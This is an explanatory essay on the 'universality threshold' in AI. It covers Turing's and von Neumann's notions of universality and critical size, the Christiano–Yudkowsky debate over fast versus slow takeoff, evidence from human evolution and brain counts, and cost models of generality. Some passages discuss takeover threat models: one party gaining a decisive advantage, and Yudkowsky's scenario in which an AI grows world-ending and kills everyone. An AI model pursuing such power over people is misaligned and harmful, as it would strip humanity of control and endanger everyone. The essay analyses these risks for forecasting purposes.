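# The universality threshold in AI and whether crossing it brings a sudden jump in usefulness

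## What the universality threshold is

The universality threshold is a supposed level of generality beyond which an AI system can learn or do nearly anything, given time. Generality means the range of tasks that a system can do, or learn to do, at a useful level. People are the usual example of something above the threshold, since the same kind of brain can learn farming, chemistry or tax law. A chess program is below it because it will never be able to translate, however long it runs.

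Some forecasters expect AI to become far more useful soon after it crosses such a threshold. They think systems just short of it are worth fairly little and the first one past it changes the world. Others think that generality comes in degrees and arrives early in a weak form, so they expect large effects well before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Which view is right affects how much warning people get. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI's future, links a sudden jump on the way to AGI to the chance that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual,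 people will probably meet smaller failures before they meet large ones.

### Universal computers

The word "universality" comes from the theory of computation, where it has an exact meaning. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealized machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into fields, each either blank or marked with a dot. At each step the machine reads one field and looks up its current state and what it read in a fixed table, which is a complete description of the machine. The table determines the next state, which way the tape moves (if it moves at all) and whether the new field ends up marked or blank. For example, a machine in state 3 that reads a dot might go into state 7, move forward one field and put a dot there.

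Computational universality is the ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Turing proved that one Turing machine can do the work of all the others, including machines of twice its size and complexity. This is possible because all these machines fit a single general description, with blanks where the particular table of instructions goes. Anyone can write a machine's table on a tape, and a universal machine can read the tape and follow the table line by line. The mathematician John von Neumann acknowledged in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata* that imitating a larger machine looks impossible at first, but he thought the method no more mysterious than reading a dictionary and a grammar and following what they say.

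The threshold for computational universality is sharp, because a machine either can imitate all other computing machines or cannot. Past that point, a bigger machine may be faster, but it can't compute anything that the smaller one couldn't compute eventually. Computational universality alone gives little support to the view, held by the physicist David Deutsch among others, that minds make a similar all-or-nothing step. Every ordinary computer is already universal, apart from the limit on its memory, yet most computers can do very few of the things that people do.

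A universal machine still needs the right program. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation, and he considered ten million practicable with the techniques of the day. He didn't see speed as an obstacle either, since electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Writing the program was the harder task. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years, provided that they never threw anything away. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead, and then teaching it. The generality that matters for AI forecasts is mostly about learning, which the theorem about universal machines doesn't address.

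The condition "given enough time and memory" can also be impossible to meet. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann granted that a network of simple switching units could in principle carry out any function of the nervous system that someone can put into precise words, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown. But he suspected that a network built this way would be much larger than the brain, and perhaps too large to fit into the physical universe. He thought the problem worth solving was to find a network that fits inside a skull and runs on the body's power supply.

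### Complexity, critical mass and Christiano's phrase

Both men also described another kind of threshold, closer to the one in today's argument. Von Neumann was puzzled that living things reproduce without losing complexity, and that over long periods their descendants have become more elaborate. Complexity should fall with each generation, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a full description of it plus the rules for building it.

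His solution combines a constructor, which builds whatever its instructions describe, a copier, which duplicates any set of instructions, and a controller, which runs the two in order. When this assembly is given a description of itself, the controller has the constructor build a second assembly, has the copier duplicate the description, and inserts the duplicate into the new assembly, which is now a full copy of the first. If the description also covers an extra device, the machine builds that too, and changing that part of the description changes the device without stopping reproduction.

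Von Neumann concluded that complexity degenerates below a certain minimum level and can sustain itself or grow above it. In his 1949 Illinois lectures, which include *Role of High Complication*, he called this minimum a "critical size" and said that above it, the process of machines building machines can become "explosive" if properly arranged. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, and admitted that all of this would stay vague until someone defined complexity properly. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, interprets him as seeking the least complexity that evolution needs, since even crystals can copy themselves. Either way, his threshold concerns what a machine can build. His construction does not determine how fast complexity grows, and a machine above the threshold need not be good at many tasks.

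Turing's version of the threshold was about ideas, and he proposed it in reply to an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He compared a mind receiving an idea to a pile of nuclear fuel hit by a neutron from outside. In a small pile, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above the critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical, and warned that he did not intend the comparison as a convincing argument.

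Much of the comparison's appeal comes from its arithmetic. If each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas, then one idea produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas, counting itself. This sum equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Small, even increases in *k* can therefore produce very large increases in the total. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden jump, used the same comparison in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), stressing the huge gap in behavior between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. But the sum does not show how fast the ideas arrive. At 1.001, the number of new ideas per round takes about 700 rounds to double, which could be a second or a century depending on how long a round lasts.

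In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a universal AI as one that would, given enough time, learn on its own and reach arbitrarily high levels of capability. The universality threshold is the point at which an AI becomes universal. Christiano used the phrase to describe a view he rejects, that AI should suddenly become much more useful when it crosses this threshold. He wrote that it is easy to arrive at this view by picturing a weak AI as a person with an impairment that shrinks over the years, until the AI crosses the threshold. He replied that if generality is so valuable, designers will give up speed or money to get it early.

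### Jumps in capability and jumps in usefulness

A "jump" here means what AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level that past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If a record has been rising by 20 points a year and a new system adds 100 at once, the discontinuity is five years. In AI Impacts' own example, one advance in the rating of chess programs in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. The size depends on which past trend one extends. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about; AI Impacts had verified about five of these.

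The method fails for measures that start from zero. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world rose by infinitely many years of progress in a day, but the jump was unimportant. The number of AI systems above the universality threshold is the same kind of measure. If the threshold exists and someone builds a system that crosses it, the number goes from zero to one, regardless of what else happens. AI Impacts suggests looking instead at a broader measure that already has a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, because a very important new technology should make a visible difference there.

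That points to usefulness, the value people get from a system after subtracting the money and effort it takes to run it, check it and fit it into their work. Usefulness can change quite differently from capability. In 2021 Yudkowsky noted that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had become good enough to start replacing other methods, which the first AlphaFold had not. This was a leap in usefulness for laboratories, but he saw little effect on the wider world from either program, because scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. He also argued that nearly complete precursors are often worth almost nothing. For example, nobody launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and saw it carry a tenth as many transactions. If he is right, smooth technical progress doesn't guarantee a smooth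 rise in value, and the dispute over the threshold is mainly about how value rises.

### Three claims that usually travel together

People who talk about the universality threshold often claim that it exists, that crossing it quickly multiplies an AI's usefulness, and that it lies near human-level AI. Each claim has defenders who doubt one of the others.

In 2018, Christiano thought researchers could probably already build an AI that was universal in his sense. He thought they had not done so because universality was not important to performance and the resulting systems would be very slow. On this view, the threshold exists but is far below human level, and crossing it brings hardly any benefit at first.

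Yudkowsky found it plausible that generality will first appear in a system cruder than a chimpanzee's brain, which also puts the threshold well below human level. He still expects capability to rise rapidly, because a company that sees the result can give the system a hundred times more computing power. Turing's critical mass falls within the human range, with most people below it. Since ordinary people can learn a very wide range of jobs, his threshold can't be the same as the one for generality.

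A threshold could also sit exactly at human level, and crossing it could make little immediate difference. Garfinkel described such a future to Lempel and colleagues. AI systems take on more human tasks each year, and individual systems become broader. Eventually one system becomes the first that can do anything a person can do, but by then it far outperforms people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems already exist.

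Usefulness can jump near human level even if there is no threshold of generality. To replace a driver, a car must be good enough at every skill driving requires, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might improve suddenly when such cars become common, though they can do nothing but drive. AI Impacts, which gives this example, doubts that such jumps happen often, since new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. Human level could likewise be a turning point for employers, who could then hand over whole jobs, even if generality remains what Garfinkel called "more of a variable than binary".

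### Jumps to AGI, jumps from AGI, and takeoff

People also confuse a jump to AGI with a jump from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates the two hypotheses. Sudden emergence is the jump to AGI, in which AI systems are mostly inconsequential until, abruptly, one is extremely capable (*Sudden emergence*, an entry in the online wiki Issawiki). Explosive aftermath is the jump from AGI, in which AI improves very rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. The older phrase "hard takeoff" can mean either one, according to Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath*.

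The universality threshold is mainly an argument for sudden emergence. Explosive aftermath is closer in spirit to von Neumann's and Turing's critical sizes, and usually rests on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. AI Impacts observes that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, and that it could start well before anyone regards AI as human-level in general. An explosion could therefore follow gradual progress. Sudden emergence also does not require the loop. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that some future type of AI, unlike today's language models, will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and that the jump will be extremely sharp even if the AI never improves itself.

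Fast and slow takeoff are the more common terms, and they describe the state of the world when very powerful AI arrives. In a fast takeoff, weaker AI has changed little by then, while in a slow one it has already transformed the economy. "Slow" is an unfortunate word because here it means smooth or continuous, and a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a fast one, as *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues.

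Under a test Christiano proposed, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double; doubling in four years requires about 19%. The four-year interval must be complete before the one-year doubling starts because, in a growing economy, any four years that contain a one-year doubling will also show a doubling. Yudkowsky expects no such four-year interval, and in his main scenario growth stays ordinary until an AI kills everyone.

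A report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measures AI's capability, whereas Christiano's test measures its effect on the economy. AI might go from 20% to 100% within a year, a fast takeoff by Davidson's measure, yet world output could stay near its old path for some time afterward if firms were slow to adopt it and regulators slow to allow it.

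## The argument from human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about 6 million years ago, and only humans build nuclear power plants. People who believe in a universality threshold often take this as evidence that one species has already crossed it. Yudkowsky kept coming back to the comparison in his 2021 comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He and Nate Soares gave another version in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

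1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. People have no extra module for engineering.
2. The main difference is size. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some changes in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that handles planning.
3. Brains grew gradually in the human lineage, getting slightly bigger and slightly better one step at a time.
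4. The difference in achievement is vast. By Yudkowsky's estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology and less than 10% of the impact on the environment.
5. Small changes in a brain's design can therefore produce an enormous change in what its owner can do.
6. If this happened with brains, it can probably happen with AI.

Yudkowsky thinks the change was in generality. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which our ancestors never needed, so natural selection can't have selected for each of these skills separately. They must be a by-product of abilities that helped people chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other.

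### What natural selection favored

Christiano accepts that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is vast but doesn't consider it strong evidence about AI. A chimpanzee's survival has little to do with making technology, doing science or building up culture, so natural selection hardly favored those abilities. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at all of them. Selection also acts only on present advantages, and on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. An ability that selection hasn't favored can improve rapidly once it does. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so he expects usefulness to rise far more steadily.

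AI Impacts similarly replies that natural selection rewarded short-term physical and social success, and that it is unclear whether humans were unusually far ahead of earlier hominids by that standard. Selecting for human-like success could probably produce an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubts the argument from brain size, because if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will be using enormous amounts of it long before AI reaches human level. Hardware could cause a jump only if the opportunity to use more of it appeared suddenly.

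Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim at generality. But he thought the reply missed what human evolution shows about which designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. If humans gained so many domains at once, then some small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must make them all accessible, and that addition is possible whether evolution or people are searching for it. He allowed that other kinds of AI might take a smoother path, and that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had gone a little way along one, with a generality that was wide but "weirdly shallow". However, he saw no reason to treat the smooth path as the default.

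Christiano and Yudkowsky both say that simple changes could make a chimpanzee much more capable. They disagree about whether AI developers could fail to discover such a change until the rest of their technology is very advanced, so that it has a huge effect when someone makes it.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, responds to this point. Ngo estimated a 50% chance that such simple changes exist for chimpanzees or other animals, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes to their AI systems. Christiano's reply requires both, so it would have about a 15% chance of being right if the two were independent. Ngo said his numbers were hard to pin down, and he moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. He noted that AI researchers have overlooked big ideas before, as when the field dismissed neural networks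 after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also suspected that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum replied that developers don't need to search better than evolution did, because they have a different target. Culture does little for an individual's short-term fitness, but it adds to usefulness, which is what developers want. This seems right as long as a small amount of the missing ability already makes a system more useful. If the ability helps only once it is nearly complete, partial progress will guide developers no better than it guided evolution. Ngo raised a related worry that developers may train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills generalize, in which case their target wouldn't be usefulness either.

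### How alike the brains are

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has tested the claim that a human brain is an enlarged primate brain. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts them. In primates, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 11 times as heavy. In rodents the exponent is 1.55, and the brain is 35 times as heavy. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that a brain of 1.5 kilograms would have 93 billion neurons under the primate rule and 12 billion under the rodent rule. Human brains have about 86 billion.

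The human brain is close to what you would expect for a primate brain its size. The same rule predicts that chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons, a third of the human number.

These figures support the first half of the argument, but they make the second half harder to explain by size alone. Herculano-Houzel noted that gorillas also have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and nobody thinks that gorillas are as far ahead of baboons as people are of gorillas. She suggested that abilities may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, perhaps with a "thresholding effect" at certain points, so that tripling the neurons in a large brain would add more ability than tripling them in a small one. That would support Yudkowsky's argument, but it is a conjecture that counting neurons can't confirm.

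The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and only about 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in humans. Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The human advantage*, therefore attributes humans' cognitive advantage to their number of cortical neurons.

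Scientists also disagree about whether the proportions changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* cites old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. A later study directed by Herculano-Houzel and reported in Neuroscience News (*Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain*) found that the region has the same share of neurons and the same relative volume in humans as in other primates. Either result is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which needs only a modest change in design. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small differences in gene regulation, which prolong growth before birth, may account for part of the human brain's larger size.

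The fossil record fits the claim that brains grew gradually, but it raises a problem about timing. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron numbers from the capacity of fossil skulls:

| Group | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
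| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion |

The brain sizes in the last row overlap with those of living people. If these estimates are about right, brains had reached their present size long before anyone farmed, wrote or smelted metal. Most of the visible gap between humans and chimpanzees opened afterward, while brains grew little or not at all.

The chapter also gives a possible reason why brains grew when they did. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the roughly 60 billion that humans have added since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain need another 360, probably more extra energy than a great ape can get from its diet. Cooking yields much more energy from the same food and saves hours of chewing. Fire may therefore have provided the kind of new opportunity to run a larger brain that AI Impacts said a hardware jump would need.

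### Apes, toddlers and accumulated culture

Learning from other people might explain the timing if size doesn't. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two accounts of what makes people different from apes. One is that humans have more general intelligence, in which case young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every task. The other is that humans have special skills for learning from a group, in which case children should do better on social tasks and roughly the same on physical ones.

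The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care center and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and reaching food with a stick. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

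| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and far better on social ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that a larger brain raises every ability together, at least at that age. But much of the social gap comes from social learning, which was tested with just three trials. The overall social score is the average of the last three rows, and leaving out social learning cuts the children's lead from 38 percentage points to 20.

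Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have favored the children. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies with these social tasks showed no sign that a human partner made a difference, and that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects. The researchers were less sure how to interpret the physical results. Children did better than both ape species at three of the four tasks about causes, such as inferring from a rattling noise which cup held the reward. The special human skill could therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

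The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading defender of the view that accumulated culture explains most of human success. European explorers have starved in places where local people lived well, although both groups had the same kind of brain. The locals had inherited methods for finding food and making clothes and tools that no single person could have invented and many users couldn't fully explain. Critics such as the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker give more credit to the individual's ability to reason about causes and improvise solutions, and see learning from others as a valuable addition. The children's success at the tasks about causes lends their view some support.

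Culture can't be the entire explanation, because something in the brain has to make it possible. The apes in the experiment grew up in close contact with people and still copied very little. Ngo considered three reasons why other species lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% probability that selection didn't directly favor cultural skills in animals with weaker abilities, 40% that these skills were of little use to such animals, and 15% that the skills were too complex to evolve in them.

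Even if cultural skills were of little use at first, culture could still have had its own threshold. Suppose that each person who knows a skill teaches it to one other, who copies it correctly with probability *p*. On average the skill reaches 1/(1 − *p*) people, counting its inventor, which is the same sum as in Turing's comparison with a nuclear pile. Ngo, drawing on experiments by Lewis and Laland, noted that raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, here from 10 people to 20. At 99%, the chain averages 100 people. If everyone teaches two people instead, a skill can keep spreading without limit once *p* is above 50%. As a very crude illustration, the social-learning scores above would put children well over that threshold and chimpanzees well under it.

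A threshold of this kind applies to a population. An individual just above it needn't be much cleverer than one just below, and the benefits take many generations to build up. This would explain why human achievement lagged so far behind growth in brain size. It also fits AI Impacts' suggestion that humans may have succeeded because of superior group intelligence, made possible by innovations such as language.

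### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch defends an all-or-nothing threshold without relying on brain size. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. He holds that there is only one kind of explainer, so an alien or an AI that can create explanations at all could understand whatever we can, and vice versa. Differences in speed and memory don't matter in principle, because people can make up for them with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Deutsch compares this universality with that of computers and finds similar jumps in number systems and other inventions.

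If he is right, no system can be 95% of an explainer, so the "somewhat worse" humanlike agent that AI Impacts imagines is either universal or unable to explain anything.

"Universality" has no single meaning. A universal system of numerals can represent any whole number but may not be able to represent fractions. A universal computer needs someone to give it a program, whereas a universal explainer would have to come up with new explanations by itself. There is no proof like Turing's for explanation, and in practice the ability doesn't seem to be all-or-nothing. Many people who can't follow general relativity can explain why a car won't start. With a pencil and enough time, they could carry out the calculations of general relativity, but they might still not understand the result.

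Even if Deutsch is right that people crossed a universality threshold, crossing it didn't make them powerful quickly. Humans with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without farming or writing. Deutsch blames the delay on societies that suppressed new ideas, so even on his account, people can be universal without getting much use out of it.

### What carries over to AI

The human brain proves that a very general learner is physically possible. It runs on roughly 500 kilocalories a day, about 25 watts, and it evolved from an ape's brain without a separate design for each field of knowledge. That counts against the view that AI can become general only by adding one specialized skill after another.

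The argument from human evolution doesn't show how close AI is to the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what took humans over it, so nobody can tell how far today's systems are from a similar point. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, which is more than six triplings. The models improved enormously, but they didn't separate from everything else the way humans separated from chimpanzees, which they should have done if tripling a network were enough by itself. However, adjustable numbers aren't neurons, and a threshold could still lie at a larger size.

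The cultural explanation applies least well to AI. Early humans had to develop language and then accumulate knowledge over thousands of generations. Language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing during training, and developers can copy a trained model exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* goes further and argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, so a way to pass on knowledge made enormous progress possible. AI training does not waste learning in this way, so a new system has no comparable gain to exploit. But a model that forgets what it learns during use does lose knowledge in a similar way, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that better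 long-term memory could be what AI is missing.

The comparison also doesn't show how long the change would take in AI. A change that took a million years is sudden by the standards of evolution, but converting that time into years of AI research requires an assumption about which quantities in the two processes correspond.

Ngo mentions a further difference in a footnote. An animal has to manage every part of its life alone, and a chimpanzee with half the skills for engineering gets nothing from them. But AI can help people before it replaces them, so an AI with a chimpanzee's mixture of strengths and gaps could be worth paying for, and developers would have a reason to build it long before they could build anything like a human.

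## How designers trade cost and speed for generality

If people will pay for an AI with large gaps, developers don't have to wait until they can build one without gaps. Christiano's main argument against a jump at the universality threshold applies this to generality itself:

1. Developers try to make each system as useful as they can with the technology they have.
2. If generality makes a system much more useful, they will give up other things to get it, such as speed or a low price.
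3. Someone will therefore build a general system as soon as there is any way to build one that is worth the cost.
4. This first general system will be slow, expensive or not very good, because nobody waited for a better one.
5. It will be only slightly more useful than the specialized systems people already have, and it will improve from there.

If this is right, AI crosses the threshold while it is still weak, and little changes on the day it does.

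The argument would not hold if generality depended on some ingredient that nobody has found, because developers then couldn't achieve it however much they spent. In the passages quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano considers such a "secret sauce" unlikely, because he sees few historical examples and because AI applications have so far depended relatively little on key insights.

Christiano also remarked that developers could already build universal AIs in 2018, though very slow ones. He thought his reasons were too complicated to set out and didn't rest his case on them, so it is hard to tell what design he had in mind. An extreme example would be a program that tries every possible program in order of length and keeps whichever does best at a task. It would eventually find a good program for anything it could test, but there are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 binary digits long,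 and trying them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no idea where the remark was heading. His best guess was that Christiano wanted to show that universality can't arrive suddenly and late if people can have it now. That reading seems right, and it makes the threshold less important than how much computation a system above it needs.

### A worked example

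Suppose a specialist tool does one task and costs 10 to build and 1 per use. A general system does every task and costs 200 to build and 5 per use. If people do *N* different tasks once each, the specialist tools cost 11*N* in total and the general system costs 200 + 5*N*. The two totals are equal at about 33 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Specialist tools | General system | Saving from the general system |
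|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 300 | None |
| 34 | 374 | 370 | 1% |
| 50 | 550 | 450 | 18% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 700 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 5,200 | 53% |

The gain is zero at the crossover and so small at 34 tasks that a buyer would hardly notice it. If the general system's running cost falls from 5 to 1, the crossover drops to 20 tasks, but the gain there is still zero.

The choice also depends on how often people repeat a task. Each use of the general system costs 4 more than using a specialist tool, so after three uses the extra cost is 12, more than the 10 it would have cost to build the tool. At a running cost of 5, the general system is therefore cheaper for tasks done once or twice, while specialist tools are cheaper for everyday work. The general system replaces those tools only as it gets cheaper to run.

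The change could still be fast. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks from the start, and the general system's running cost per task halves every year. People switch to it when that cost reaches 10.8, because its total cost then matches the 11,000 for specialist tools. A year later the running cost is 5.4 and the total is 5,600. The total had been flat for years, and it has nearly halved in twelve months without any jump. Christiano expects a similar bend in each field, with a fairly rapid change in slope when AI's output overtakes people's.

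Yudkowsky's objection to the argument is largely about what happens after the bend. He expects a company to give a crude general system more computing power, and the system might also have strengths that early humans lacked, such as writing code or mastering Go after a day of playing against itself. He says Christiano's slow takeoff requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, arriving at least four years before one that can grow into something world-ending. The trade-off argument doesn't establish that such an AI would arrive that early.

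Now suppose that nobody can build a general system until someone has a particular insight, and that the running cost is already 5 when the insight comes. With 1,000 tasks, the total cost drops at once from 11,000 to 5,200. More tasks also become worth doing. Nobody would spend 11 on a tool for a one-off task worth 8, but many people would spend 5 to have the general system do it. It also becomes possible to do tasks that no specialist could do, perhaps because they are different every time.

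The size of the jump depends on how late the insight comes. If it had come when the running cost was 10.8, the total would have stayed at 11,000. If cheaper computer chips would have halved the running cost every year anyway, the drop to 5,200 means the insight came a little over a year late. An insight seven years late would cut the total to about 284, a fall of 97%. If the running cost falls mainly because people gain experience with general systems, a late insight would produce a smaller drop. Christiano also focuses on this timing in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He says that whether there is a discontinuity depends mainly on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a very big deal, and he thinks they build it somewhat before.

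### Payoff thresholds

The value of generality might not rise smoothly, even if its cost falls smoothly. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve a little every year but at some point become good enough to reach the next island.

AI Impacts answers by supposing that guns currently shoot at 100 meters per second, and that a gun is a hundred times more useful just above 500 meters per second than just below it. Manufacturers can then charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so they will keep putting effort into it until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it goes on sale, the speed of guns jumps, but the price rises so much that value for money barely changes. AI Impacts concludes that there is more reason to expect smooth progress in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures.

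AI Impacts says this argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how much evidence supports it. Its one example is nuclear weapons, which brought a large jump in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

The argument works only if manufacturers know that 500 meters per second is special and know some expensive way of reaching it. If they have no idea how to go beyond 100, spending more won't help, and the first person to work it out may find that the faster gun is cheap to make. AI Impacts discusses this case of a missing insight separately, as the idea that intelligence might come down to one simple algorithm that people could discover in a single step. It replies that people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare, so we would need some reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions.

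Software is probably not an exception, even though copying it costs very little. Whoever develops one AGI could soon be running a huge number of them. But AI Impacts points out that all software is cheap to copy, and new programs rarely cause a jump because many copies of a slightly worse program usually exist already. A new audio player, for example, mostly replaces older ones. Cheap copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could start one.

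### Precursors that are worth very little

Yudkowsky doubts that there will be a slightly worse program to replace. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that a system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95% of the ability, and that 95% of the technology need not bring even 10% of the impact. An almost critical pile certainly existed before the first nuclear reactor started working in a squash court at the University of Chicago, but only about an hour before. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer weren't airplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in how well computers played.

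The Chicago pile and the Flyer crossed sharp physical thresholds, but neither was very useful at first. The pile ran at about half a watt on its first day, and the longest of the Flyer's first flights lasted 59 seconds. Power stations and airlines came years later, after many improvements. Both inventions were weak and expensive at first, as Christiano predicts general AI will be. They show that an ability can appear suddenly, but that isn't enough to support Yudkowsky's position if the dispute is about usefulness.

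The atomic bomb is a better example for him. A commenter on one of the economist Robin Hanson's blog posts observed that the many small improvements leading up to the bomb added nothing to the largest possible nuclear explosion, which then went from zero to 22 kilotons. AI Impacts would reply that the jump was much smaller per dollar. That is a fair point about the economics of bombing, but it would do little to reassure anyone worried about what an AI could do as soon as it works.

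AlphaGo is the only one of these cases that involves AI. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, discussed a later version that became stronger than the original without using human games or centuries of human knowledge about Go. The original had one neural network for proposing moves and another for judging positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, trained by playing against itself, and was better than any human after three days. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than the best humans. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simpler and better design can bring very fast gains even if the AI does nothing to improve itself.

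AlphaGo Zero gave up specialized knowledge and played better, which counts against the assumption that generality always has a drawback. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on that assumption. If generality has no drawback, developers have even more reason to adopt it early.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates how far Go programs departed from the trend. Before DeepMind took an interest, the best programs came from very small efforts, and a single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the leading programs. Progress speeds up when a large laboratory moves into a field like that, and Christiano estimates that the resulting jump equaled a few years of ordinary progress. He doesn't expect the same with AGI, because by then companies will have invested trillions of dollars and already made the easy improvements. He says his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI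 research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

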